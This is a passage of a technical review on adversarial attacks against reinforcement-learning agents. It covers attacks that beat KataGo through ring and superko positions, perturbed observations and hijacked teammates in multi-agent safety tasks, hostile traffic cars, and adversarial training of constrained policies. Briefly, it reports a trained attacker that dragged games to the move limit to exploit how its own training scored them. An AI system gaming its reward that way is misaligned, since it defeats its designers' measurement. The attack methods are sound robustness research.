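In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. If the opponent fills all the liberties, the whole group comes off the board. A group can become permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

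The attacker first leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. For a long time KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak stones inside it, as even an amateur would. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, KataGo misses many chances to do this and still predicts a win after the ring can no longer be saved. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

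Nobody fully understands why the network misjudges rings. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator suggests that the network relies on patterns that hold for ordinary groups. For example, a common rule of thumb is to check the four points diagonally next to an eye to tell whether it is real. In a group that loops back on itself, this rule can make a real eye look false. Human players make this mistake too, but they usually understand the exception once somebody explains it.

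Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply at the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels, so they are probably involved in the error, although this doesn't explain how the network evaluates a position.

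Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, and a person could adapt better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including FineArt, whose code and network are private.

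Finding the weakness took years of processor time, but the human wins show that a person who has read about it can exploit it without further computation.

### Strong average play and rare failures

Self-play can leave a program vulnerable to hostile opponents, even though the program spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to win. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real training falls short of that ideal because the program mostly sees positions that players like itself produce. Rings are rare in those games, so mistakes about them hardly affect its results.

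Suppose a program loses whenever a certain position arises, which happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. Fixing the flaw would raise its win rate in ordinary games by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, too little for any practical test to detect. But an opponent that can bring about the position in every game would reduce the win rate to zero, however rarely ordinary opponents produce it.

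A constrained policy with a low average cost, like a Go program with a high win rate, may still fail in situations that rarely come up by chance. KataGo is strong evidence of this because it was far better than any human on average, and many professionals had used it for years without finding the weakness.

However, none of these victims had a safety constraint, and losing a game isn't a safety violation. Attacks that only lowered simulated robots' reward often left the robots safe, and sometimes made them safer. The humanoid experiments are somewhat closer to physical danger because the victims fell over, but nobody counted falls as a cost or trained the victims to limit them. Measuring how opponents affect safety requires shared environments in which the victims have cost limits.

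Go also differs from many physical tasks in that KataGo's failures were clearly avoidable, since a better player in its position would have saved the ring. On a road, a determined driver may be able to hit a car whatever the car does, in which case no amount of training could prevent every collision.

### Retraining the humanoid victims

The obvious defense is to train the victim against its attacker. Gleave and colleagues did this for the runner in the game You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. But a runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker. When the retraining alternated at random between the two opponents, the runner kept more of that skill, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining.

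Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging because the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent's posture. They suggested that training against a growing and varied population of opponents might protect it further. But if the only concern is whether the runner falls, one round of retraining achieved little, because a new adversary could still make it lose.

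### KataGo's practice on ring positions

KataGo's developers began a milder form of adversarial training in December 2022. They started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. They kept the share small to try to correct the mistake without weakening ordinary play.

The defense worked against the existing attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it without search, and all 50 games with 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5% with 100,000, still by capturing rings of stones.

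*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo's network from December 2023, which had been through a year of this practice. A new ring attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. Another attacker, trained from a version that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, found a different weakness.

This "gift" attack uses a rule called superko, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. KataGo unnecessarily lets the attacker capture two stones, in a shape where it could normally take one back at once. In the position the attacker has set up, superko forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that would otherwise have been lost survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different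 superko rule. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, and the same shape is usually harmless, so the network had probably learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

The developer added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which captures larger, more oblong groups. It won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

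### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Adding examples by hand only protects against attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to find all the attacks in advance by training the victim and an attacker in turn. In each round, they trained the victim until it resisted the latest attacker, then froze the victim and trained the attacker until it won again or reached its compute limit. The victim played 18% of its practice games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

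After nine rounds, the final victim beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time when it had at least moderate search. But the last attacker, trained against that victim, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Because that attacker had developed alongside the victim, Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers separately. One started from the early version that hadn't learned about rings and never played against any of the intermediate victims. It still found a ring attack and won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when the victim used 4,096. The defense therefore protected against some new attackers, provided the victim had time to search.

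After adversarial training, the final victim was weaker in ordinary play than the original KataGo network, which won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. Some of this loss in strength may come from the practice games, since Tseng and colleagues left out several features of KataGo's normal training.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to resist them. The researchers concluded that finding many different attacks with less computation would help the defender most. They also suggested letting victims keep adapting while an attacker probes them, although the policy would then differ from the one tested before deployment.

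### A different kind of network

All the programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Such a network might learn to evaluate a group from local features without detecting whether the group forms a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used one.

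The transformer-based Go program reached roughly the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just below superhuman at that setting. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 78% even when the transformer searched 65,536. The transformer also misjudged rings of stones on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information doesn't have far to travel.

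So the weakness can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the self-play process all these programs share, since an opponent that plays the same way gives the program little incentive to explore rings. Their transformer had much less training than KataGo, and they don't rule out that a deeper one would do better.

### What each new attacker cost

The table shows results for the attackers that researchers trained after each defense. The third column gives each attacker's additional training in days on one V100 GPU, excluding the training of the earlier attacker it started from. The fourth column includes that earlier training and compares the total with the victim's training.

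| Victim | New attack | Added training (days) | Total, relative to victim | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | about 5,100 | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
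| After nine rounds | Separate, from early version | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Separate, from original ring attacker | 211 | 9% | 91% (512) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The 467% for the transformer mostly reflects how little training the victim had, rather than the success of the defense. Adapting the existing attacker took 409 days, less than the 563 days Tseng and colleagues spent on the transformer itself.

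The win rates are lower than the original attacker's 97%, and several drop steeply when the victim searches more, so the defenses did make KataGo harder to beat. It is less clear that they made successful attacks harder to find. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional days, about a quarter of what the ring attack on the weaker December network had needed. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attacker had a slow training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. If they are right, the amount of training needed for one successful attack is a poor measure of a victim's robustness, since it depends heavily on how that training happened to go.

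The attackers' training can go wrong in other ways too. At one stage, the gift attacker learned to drag out 59% of its games to the move limit, when the training program would score the unfinished position. It stopped only after Tseng and colleagues scored those games as worse than the heaviest normal defeat. Without that correction, they might have trained an attacker that exploited the scoring of its own training games, and learned too little about KataGo.

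They also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the amount of computation. A program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point and reliably get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard. Against the ring attacks on the May 2024 network and the transformer, and against the last attacker in the nine-round series, an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring in time. Against the separate attacker that started from the early version, an amateur would only have to avoid filling the last liberty of their own group, and against the gift attack, they would not offer the gift.

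### The contest in 2026

Later work has reduced the weakness further without removing it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, which lowered the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. According to an earlier version of the work, *ResTNet* (2024), that figure comes from 24 games against the existing ring attacker. KataGo's 2023 network did even better against the same attacker but lost nearly half its games once the attacker had trained against it, so the hybrid's result is weak evidence of how it would fare against a new attacker.

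In his interview with Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the great majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because there are so many possible cases. Rings differ in size, in the eyes they contain and in the number of liberties each neighboring group has, and there can be further fights or even another ring inside. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he added that an attacker usually settles on one or two flaws that work and has little reason to look for the rest. Fixing every attack researchers have found would therefore still leave many flaws.

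KataGo has since begun using transformer networks. According to its update log, the first official release with them came out on July 29, 2026, and the main training run began switching to them on August 25. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. These ratings come entirely from games between KataGo networks, so they measure average strength, which the older networks also had when they lost to the ring attack.

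Nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks. They have had far more training than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues defeated, and KataGo's practice games have included ring positions for years. It is unknown whether that is enough to protect them, and finding out would require freezing one network's weights and training a new attacker against it.

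## Compromised teammates and bystanders in systems with safety limits

Many systems that need safety limits use several agents that work together, such as a fleet of cars or the fingers of a robot hand. When an attacker makes one agent err, the others may correct the error or make it worse. The attacker can falsify what some agents observe, take over an agent's actions, or bring in an outsider with no part in the team's task. So far, researchers have measured a team's safety cost under attack by falsifying observations. In studies of hijacked teammates and outsiders, they have mostly counted lost games and failed trips instead.

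### How teammates share a safety limit

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) extended the constrained problem to teams. The agents earn a shared reward, and each agent $i$ has its own cost and limit:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c,i}^\pi\le\kappa_i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $\pi$ is the joint policy, which combines all the agents' policies. Each agent acts on its own local observation, but its cost can depend on every agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues attacked teams of this kind and measured the harm to the whole team by adding up the agents' costs.

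In one of their tasks, several cars cross an intersection that has no traffic lights. The cost of each step is

$$c=\alpha\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[d_{ij}\le d_{\text{safe}}]\,\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{safe}}-\text{TTC}_{ij}).$$

$d_{ij}$ is the distance between two cars, $\text{TTC}_{ij}$ is the time until they would collide at their current velocities, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. A pair of cars adds to the cost only if they are close together and about to collide. If one car enters the intersection too early, the other can often remove the danger by braking.

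Errors that are harmless alone can also combine to break a safety limit. Suppose two robots carry a tray, and one end must never be more than 4 centimeters higher than the other. If a false reading makes one robot lift its end by 3 centimeters, the tray stays within the limit, and the other robot can level it by lifting too. If false readings make one robot lift by 3 centimeters and the other lower by 3, the difference is 6 centimeters, which breaks the limit. But if both robots lift by 3 centimeters, the tray stays level, so an attacker who chooses each robot's error separately might pick errors that cancel out.

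### An attack that expects compensation

Zhu and colleagues' attacker compromises a random subset of $m$ agents and can change each one's observation by up to $\epsilon$. The remaining agents, called healthy here, still see accurate observations. The attacker knows the full environment state and has white-box access to the policies and critics.

At each step, the attacker begins by choosing harmful actions for the compromised agents:

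$$a_M^*=\arg\max_{a_M}\ \min_{v}\ Q_c(s,\,a_M,\,a_U+v).$$

Here $a_M$ are the compromised agents' actions, $a_U$ are the actions the healthy agents would normally take, and $v$ is a small change the healthy agents might make to reduce the cost. The attacker then searches for false observations that make the compromised agents act as closely as possible to the chosen actions.

To see what the inner minimum adds, suppose the attacker can make a car drift toward the next lane or brake suddenly. Drifting would raise the predicted cost by 10, but the neighboring cars could cancel 8 of that by moving over. Braking would raise it by 6, and they could cancel only 1. The maximum-cost attack would make the car drift, because it maximizes the predicted cost without accounting for the other cars' response. The new attack would make the car brake, because that leaves an increase of 5 after the other cars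 respond, instead of 2.

Choosing the actions jointly isn't entirely new, since the maximum-cost attack in the comparison experiments also adjusted all the compromised agents' observations together, using a critic that takes the whole team's actions as input. The main differences are the separate step of choosing target actions and the allowance for compensation.

Zhu and colleagues prove that healthy agents can cancel a small rise in cost if the team is at its safety boundary and the healthy agents' actions affect the cost. The proof doesn't show that trained policies do this. The formula also treats the healthy agents' response as immediate. In fact, all agents act simultaneously, so the healthy ones can respond only at later steps, after the attack has changed what they see. In a test at the intersection, modeling the response still made the attacker's prediction of how the healthy cars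 changed their actions at the next step more accurate.

A second version of the attack replaces the cost critic with the reward critic. The inner minimum then models healthy agents as reducing the team's reward, which is a strange assumption about teammates trying to restore safety.

### How the bound grows with the number of compromised agents

Zhu and colleagues extend Liu and colleagues' single-agent bound to teams. If the attacker interferes for one step, the expected cost rises by at most

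$$2m^2\epsilon L_{\max}c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$L_{\max}$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any agent's policy, and $c_{\text{ind}}$ limits how much one agent's action can affect the cost. The bound grows linearly with $\epsilon$ and quadratically with $m$. One factor of $m$ appears because false observations can shift the team's action probabilities by up to $mL_{\max}\epsilon$. The other appears because $m$ agents changing their actions can alter the predicted cost by up to $m$ times as much as one agent can.

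This is an upper bound, not a law that anyone has measured, so it doesn't mean that three compromised agents do nine times as much damage as one. The square isn't even necessary, because the same assumptions lead to a smaller bound. Let $B$ be the most that one agent's action can change the predicted cost, and replace the compromised agents' normal policies with their attacked ones, one agent at a time. Each replacement shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most $L_{\max}\epsilon$ and leaves everyone else's alone, so it raises the expected cost by at most $L_{\max}\epsilon B$. After $m$ replacements, the total is at most

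$$mL_{\max}\epsilon B,$$

compared with $2m^2L_{\max}\epsilon B$ from the published derivation. For three agents, the published bound is six times as large.

Zhu and colleagues take their bound as a sign that compromising more agents may do more harm than using larger perturbations. But in the smaller bound, doubling the number of compromised agents has the same effect as doubling the perturbation size $\epsilon$, so the theory gives no reason to expect a difference.

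They also bound the damage from a $K$-step attack by multiplying the one-step bound by $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 9.6 for a ten-step attack and approaches 100 as $K$ grows.

### Six agents controlling two robot hands

The most detailed results come from a simulated task in which two robot hands turn two objects toward a desired position. Six agents control different parts of the hands. A step has a cost of 1 if one particular finger of the first hand moves outside its permitted range.

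The victim policies were trained with four constrained algorithms. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO are team versions of PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization, from the 2021 paper that introduced the team problem. HASAC-Lagrangian also uses a Lagrange multiplier, and WCMASAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. The table shows the average cost per episode with three agents compromised and a budget of 0.06.

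| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Maximum cost | New attack, cost version | New attack, reward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 122.6 | 129.8 | 122.5 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 26.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 | 50.1 |

The attack on MAPPO-Lagrangian raised the cost from 0 to 21.4, while the reward rose from 619 to 627. The cost version also left the reward slightly higher for the other three victims, so it was reward-stealthy in every case. Zhu and colleagues don't report a cost limit for this task, so we can't tell whether the attack broke one.

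The improvement over the maximum-cost attack is small. Against MAPPO-Lagrangian, the maximum-cost attack had already raised the cost to 18.6, and the two results overlap heavily, with spreads of 9.3 and 9.6. In paired comparisons, the new attack raised the cost by an average of 2.8 more, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 5.57. The cost version had a higher average than the maximum-cost attack in all 12 comparisons, which covered four victims with one, two or three compromised agents, but the interval included zero in four of them.

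Random noise damaged MACPO and HASAC-Lagrangian about as much as the cost version did. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that noise is less stealthy because it lowers the reward. But MACPO's reward fell by only 29, and its spread was 55, so a single episode might not have looked unusual. These two teams may therefore be at risk from ordinary sensor faults as well as from attackers.

The next table shows how much the cost version of the new attack added to each victim's clean cost.

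| Victim | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| MACPO | 40.4 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| WCMASAC | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.1 |
| HASAC-Lagrangian | 8.4 | 16.2 | 19.9 |

Compromising three agents instead of one multiplied the added cost by between 1.6 and 3.2, far less than the factor of nine expected if added cost grew with the square of the number of compromised agents. Part of this growth may come from how the task defines cost. If only one of the six agents controls the finger that counts toward the cost, compromising one agent at random includes that agent a sixth of the time, and compromising three includes it half the time.

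The cost didn't rise steadily with $\epsilon$ either. Against WCMASAC, the attack on two or three agents did the most damage at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.06 and less at larger values. A perfect attacker would never do less damage with a larger $\epsilon$, so this again suggests an imperfect search or critic.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked six agents that jointly control a running robot in a corridor with moving obstacles, where the reward version did the most damage to all four victims. At the intersection, they compromised only one car, and choosing its target action separately still raised the cost. One compromised car leaves nothing to coordinate, so some of the attack's advantage must come from how it searches.

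They suggest that safety rules may make teams easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits behave more predictably. Their experiments don't test this idea, because all four victims had learned under a constraint and there was no unconstrained team for comparison.

### When a teammate is under the attacker's control

An attacker who controls an agent's actions isn't limited by $\epsilon$ or by how the agent's policy responds to false readings. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies teammates that appear to work normally while an attacker overwrites their actions. A "Byzantine" component is one that keeps running but behaves wrongly. Filtering out suspicious messages can't stop such an attack, because the harm comes from the actions themselves.

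The paper constructs two simple problems that look identical to a learner under attack. In at least one of them, the learner's shortfall in security grows with every episode, even though its shortfall in reward is zero. This result is a theoretical counterpart to the reward-stealthy attacks on single robots.

An attacker can also target the teammates that try to help a disrupted agent. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this in the video game StarCraft II by disrupting one unit and then the teammates that responded. In one battle, one teammate was trying to heal the first unit, another was guarding it, and two were fighting the enemies around it. Without their help the unit died, and the team later lost. This supports the idea that it matters whether teammates can compensate for a disrupted agent, but the experiment measured defeats,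 not violations of a safety limit.

Taking over an agent also removes a useful member of the team, and that loss alone can do damage. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that making one teammate act at random could severely increase a team's failure rate. Experiments with hijacked teammates therefore need a comparison in which the teammate acts at random.

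### Bystanders in traffic

Peng and colleagues' own attack uses agents that are neither the victim's teammates nor its opponents. In Highway-env, a simple driving simulator, these bystanders are other cars on the road. Peng and colleagues suggest that a company might use such an attack to make a competitor's self-driving cars crash.

The attackers don't know the victims' reward and see only part of the road. At the end of each episode, they learn whether the victims failed. A neural network with a memory then divides this result among the individual steps. Its training minimizes

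$$\Big(R-\sum_t \hat r_t\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the final result and $\hat r_t$ is the estimated contribution of step $t$. The attackers then have feedback at every step, which makes learning easier.

On a highway with three victims, three attackers and two other vehicles, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim and the same number of other cars, it fell from 72% to 28%. The paper's examples of driving failures include collisions, timeouts and driving against the traffic. A car that waits safely behind an obstruction until time runs out can therefore count as a failure, so the drop in success rate doesn't show how many more dangerous events there were.

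It's also unclear how the bystanders cause these failures. Gleave and colleagues separated deception from physical obstruction by preventing a victim from observing its opponent. Peng and colleagues report no such test for driving, where the bystander cars may simply have obstructed the victims. In StarCraft II, the neutral units didn't directly harm the victims' army, but the victims' win rate still fell from at least 95% to at most 10% on four maps.

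Retraining the victims gave limited protection. On one StarCraft II map, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defense designed for two-player games, did better on a simpler map, where the victims won 82% of games under attack and 98% without an attack. Their win rate under attack fell to 38% after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

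### Attack rewards written by a language model

An adversary rewarded only for winning has to discover the victim's weaknesses by chance. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write more informative rewards. The model proposed four reward functions, and a separate attacker trained briefly with each. A second copy of GPT-4o used the training results to pick the best function, and the first copy wrote four more based on it. After four rounds, the attacker trained fully with the final choice.

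Jiang and colleagues then trained the attacker further on critical states, where a mistake by the victim is especially damaging. To find these states, they trained another policy to choose a limited number of states where replacing the victim's action with a random one would reduce the victim's reward the most.

They tested the attack in three highway tasks, where an adversarial car tried to stop the victim from merging or exiting, or cut in front of it. Of the two older attacks in the table, one rewards the adversary for winning, and the other rewards it for raising its own reward and lowering the victim's. The last column comes from a separate test in which the victim followed its normal policy.

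| Task | Guided by GPT-4o | Win-only reward | Fixed reward for both players | Victim's failures in separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 60% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| Exiting | 55% | 28% | 41% | 39% |
| Cutting in | 54% | 27% | 33% | 41% |

The attack guided by GPT-4o clearly did better than the older attacks, but it is harder to tell how much harm it added, because Jiang and colleagues don't specify which opponent the victims faced in the separate test. If it was ordinary traffic, the victims failed in about two-fifths of trials without the attack, and the attack raised that by only 13 to 17 percentage points.

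The separate test also shows that the timing of errors matters. Random actions at arbitrary moments increased the failure rate by 4 to 6 points, while the same number at critical states increased it by 27 to 31. But here too, failures included missed exits as well as unsafe driving, and the study did not measure safety cost.

### Adversarial cars and constrained drivers

Researchers have trained hostile traffic for years, mainly to find faults in driving systems. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained an adversary to cause collisions with two collision-avoidance systems in order to compare the systems' reliability.

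Some later studies tried to rule out crashes that no driver could prevent. *ARC* (2021) uses a lead car that tries to make the car behind hit it, but restricts the lead car's movements so that the follower can always avoid a collision by driving well. *FREA* (2024) instead estimates the situations from which the tested car could still escape, and trains the surrounding cars to threaten it in those situations. This produced many near misses and fewer unavoidable collisions.

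More recent studies have trained adversarial cars against drivers trained with standard algorithms. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested drivers trained with PPO and two other unconstrained methods, and measured collisions and departures from the road. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surrounded a PPO driver with hostile cars on a three-lane highway and measured how much reward it lost. *WorldOcc* (November 2026) described a trained traffic policy that threatened the tested car more than a scripted aggressive driver did, but did not leave the road or endanger other cars much more often.

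Two studies come closer to testing safety limits. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports the reward and safety cost of trained drivers in adversarial traffic, but it compares ways of generating that traffic for training, so it doesn't show whether a cost limit helps. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a driver trained with a Lagrangian constraint, but its adversary falsifies the driver's observations rather than controlling another car.

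No published experiment appears to have trained another vehicle or robot to raise the safety cost of a victim that learned under a cost limit, so it is still an open question whether such a limit helps in hostile traffic. A constrained driver may leave larger gaps and have more time to react, but another car could exploit this caution by repeatedly moving into the gap and braking.

Researchers could train constrained and unconstrained drivers on the same roads and reward an adversary for increasing each driver's safety cost. They would need to exclude unavoidable collisions and count blocked trips separately from dangerous ones. They could also add a randomly driven car to measure how much of the harm came from the adversary's training rather than from heavier traffic.

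## Training constrained policies on perturbed observations

Ordinary constrained training measures cost only when the policy's observations are accurate, so it doesn't discourage the policy from exceeding its cost limit when they are false. Researchers have tried attacking policies during training, penalizing them for reacting strongly to small changes in their observations, and applying the cost limit to an estimate of the worst-case cost. Each method has greatly reduced the cost policies incur under some attacks. But two studies that tested largely the same policies reached different conclusions about which method works best, and protected policies usually earn less reward when there is no attack.

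### Attacking the policy as it learns

Liu and colleagues wanted a policy that would earn as much reward as possible under attack, $V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}$, and still respect its cost limit against every attacker within the budget. They couldn't train against every attacker, so they used either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack. Their method, ADV-PPOL, runs PPO-Lagrangian with that attack switched on. Each round has four steps:

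1. The policy acts in the simulator while the attacker alters its observations.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy from those episodes. The Lagrange multiplier now rises whenever the cost under attack is above the limit.
3. The algorithm updates the reward and cost critics, which the attacker uses to choose its next false observations.
4. The perturbation budget grows a little, until it reaches its final value.

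The budget starts small because a full-strength attacker could keep an untrained policy from exploring, and the policy might learn only to be cautious. The method takes a lot of computation. The attacker may need up to 200 gradient steps to find one false observation, and training the car took 100 rounds of 40,000 simulator steps. Liu and colleagues warn that training might also become unstable on more complex problems.

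The table compares ADV-PPOL with undefended PPO-Lagrangian policies. The cost columns give the average episode cost under the more damaging of the two critic attacks, against a limit of 5. The test budget was the same as the final training budget.

| Task | Clean reward, undefended | Clean reward, trained on maximum cost | Clean reward, trained on maximum reward | Attacked cost, undefended | Attacked cost, trained on maximum cost | Attacked cost, trained on maximum reward |
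|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 498 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 226 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 596 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 275 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 358 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 123 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost in every task, and almost to zero on Car-Run. Training on random noise did not give the same protection. On Car-Run, it lowered the cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0, but the cost under each of the two critic attacks was still 184.

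### What the protection costs in reward

Judging by their rewards in the Run task, adversarial training seems to have taught both the car and the ant to keep a margin below the speed limit. Under the maximum-cost attack, the defended car's reward rose from 506 to 553, slightly less than the 561 that the undefended car earned without an attack. Reward in this task mostly measures distance, so without an attack the defended car probably drove about 10% slower than the undefended one, and the attack only brought it back to just below the speed limit. The ant's reward followed the same pattern, rising from 615 to 675 under attack, compared with 703 for the undefended ant.

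The car would need a margin of only about 3% if the attacker could do no more than make its speed reading 0.05 too low. But the attacker can also alter all the other readings, which may be why the car gave up 10%.

Reward losses were larger on the Circle tasks, at 34% to 56%. On Car-Circle, the clean reward fell from 447 to 270. To keep a margin on this task, the car has to stay farther from both edges of the safe strip, which takes it away from the circle it is supposed to follow and lowers its reward.

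The amount of reward lost to adversarial training also depends on how cautious the original policy was. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm. On Car-Circle, training on the maximum-reward attack cut the cost under attack from 49 to below 2 and left the clean reward about the same, at 306 compared with 304 for the undefended car. But the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car had a much higher clean reward, 447. The defended cars from both algorithms all had clean rewards between 269 and 306.

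Some loss of performance may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues (2020) constructed a three-state problem in which the policy that is best with accurate observations earns no reward under attack. A policy that acts at random does better because its actions don't depend on what it observes. They also proved that some problems have no policy that is best in every state under the strongest attack, so a designer may have to accept worse results from one starting state to get better results from another.

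### A guarantee that needs a perfect attacker

Liu and colleagues' guarantee that a policy safe under the maximum-cost attacker is safe under all others holds only if that attacker is the true worst case. Their training loop uses a greedy attacker, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, make the same point about attacks on reward. They note that an attacker with an ordinary critic is weaker than one whose critic was trained on the attacked policy.

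Liu and colleagues do not account for this difference in their proof. They define the attacker with the ordinary critic, then treat that attacker as if it maximized cost under continuing attack.

Their own results contain counterexamples. The policies trained on the maximum-cost attack had average costs of at most 3.0 under that attack in all six tasks. If the attack had been perfect, no other attack with the same budget could have caused a higher cost. But the maximum-reward attack caused average costs of 5.3 to 13.5 in five of the tasks, all above the limit. On Drone-Circle, even MAD, which uses neither critic, caused a cost of 7.6.

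Training on the maximum-reward attack has a weaker theoretical guarantee. Even if the training worked perfectly, it would ensure only that no attack could make the policy "tempting", meaning that it earns more reward than the best safe policy. An attack could still lower the reward and push the cost over the limit. On Drone-Circle, the MAD attack reduced the reward of a policy trained this way from 358 to 315 and raised its cost from 0.5 to 12.3.

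### Penalizing sensitivity instead

Zhang and colleagues' own defense leaves the training episodes unattacked. They call an MDP with an observation adversary a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), and they proved that in such a problem

$$\max_s\big[V_r^\pi(s)-V_r^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\tilde s\in B^\epsilon(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big],$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}.$$

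Here $\nu^*$ is the attacker that lowers reward the most, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward possible in a single step. If false observations hardly change the policy's action probabilities, the attacker can't take away much reward. The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$, although no policy can earn a discounted total of more than $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound is useful because it identifies what training should reduce, which is the change in action probabilities that false observations cause.

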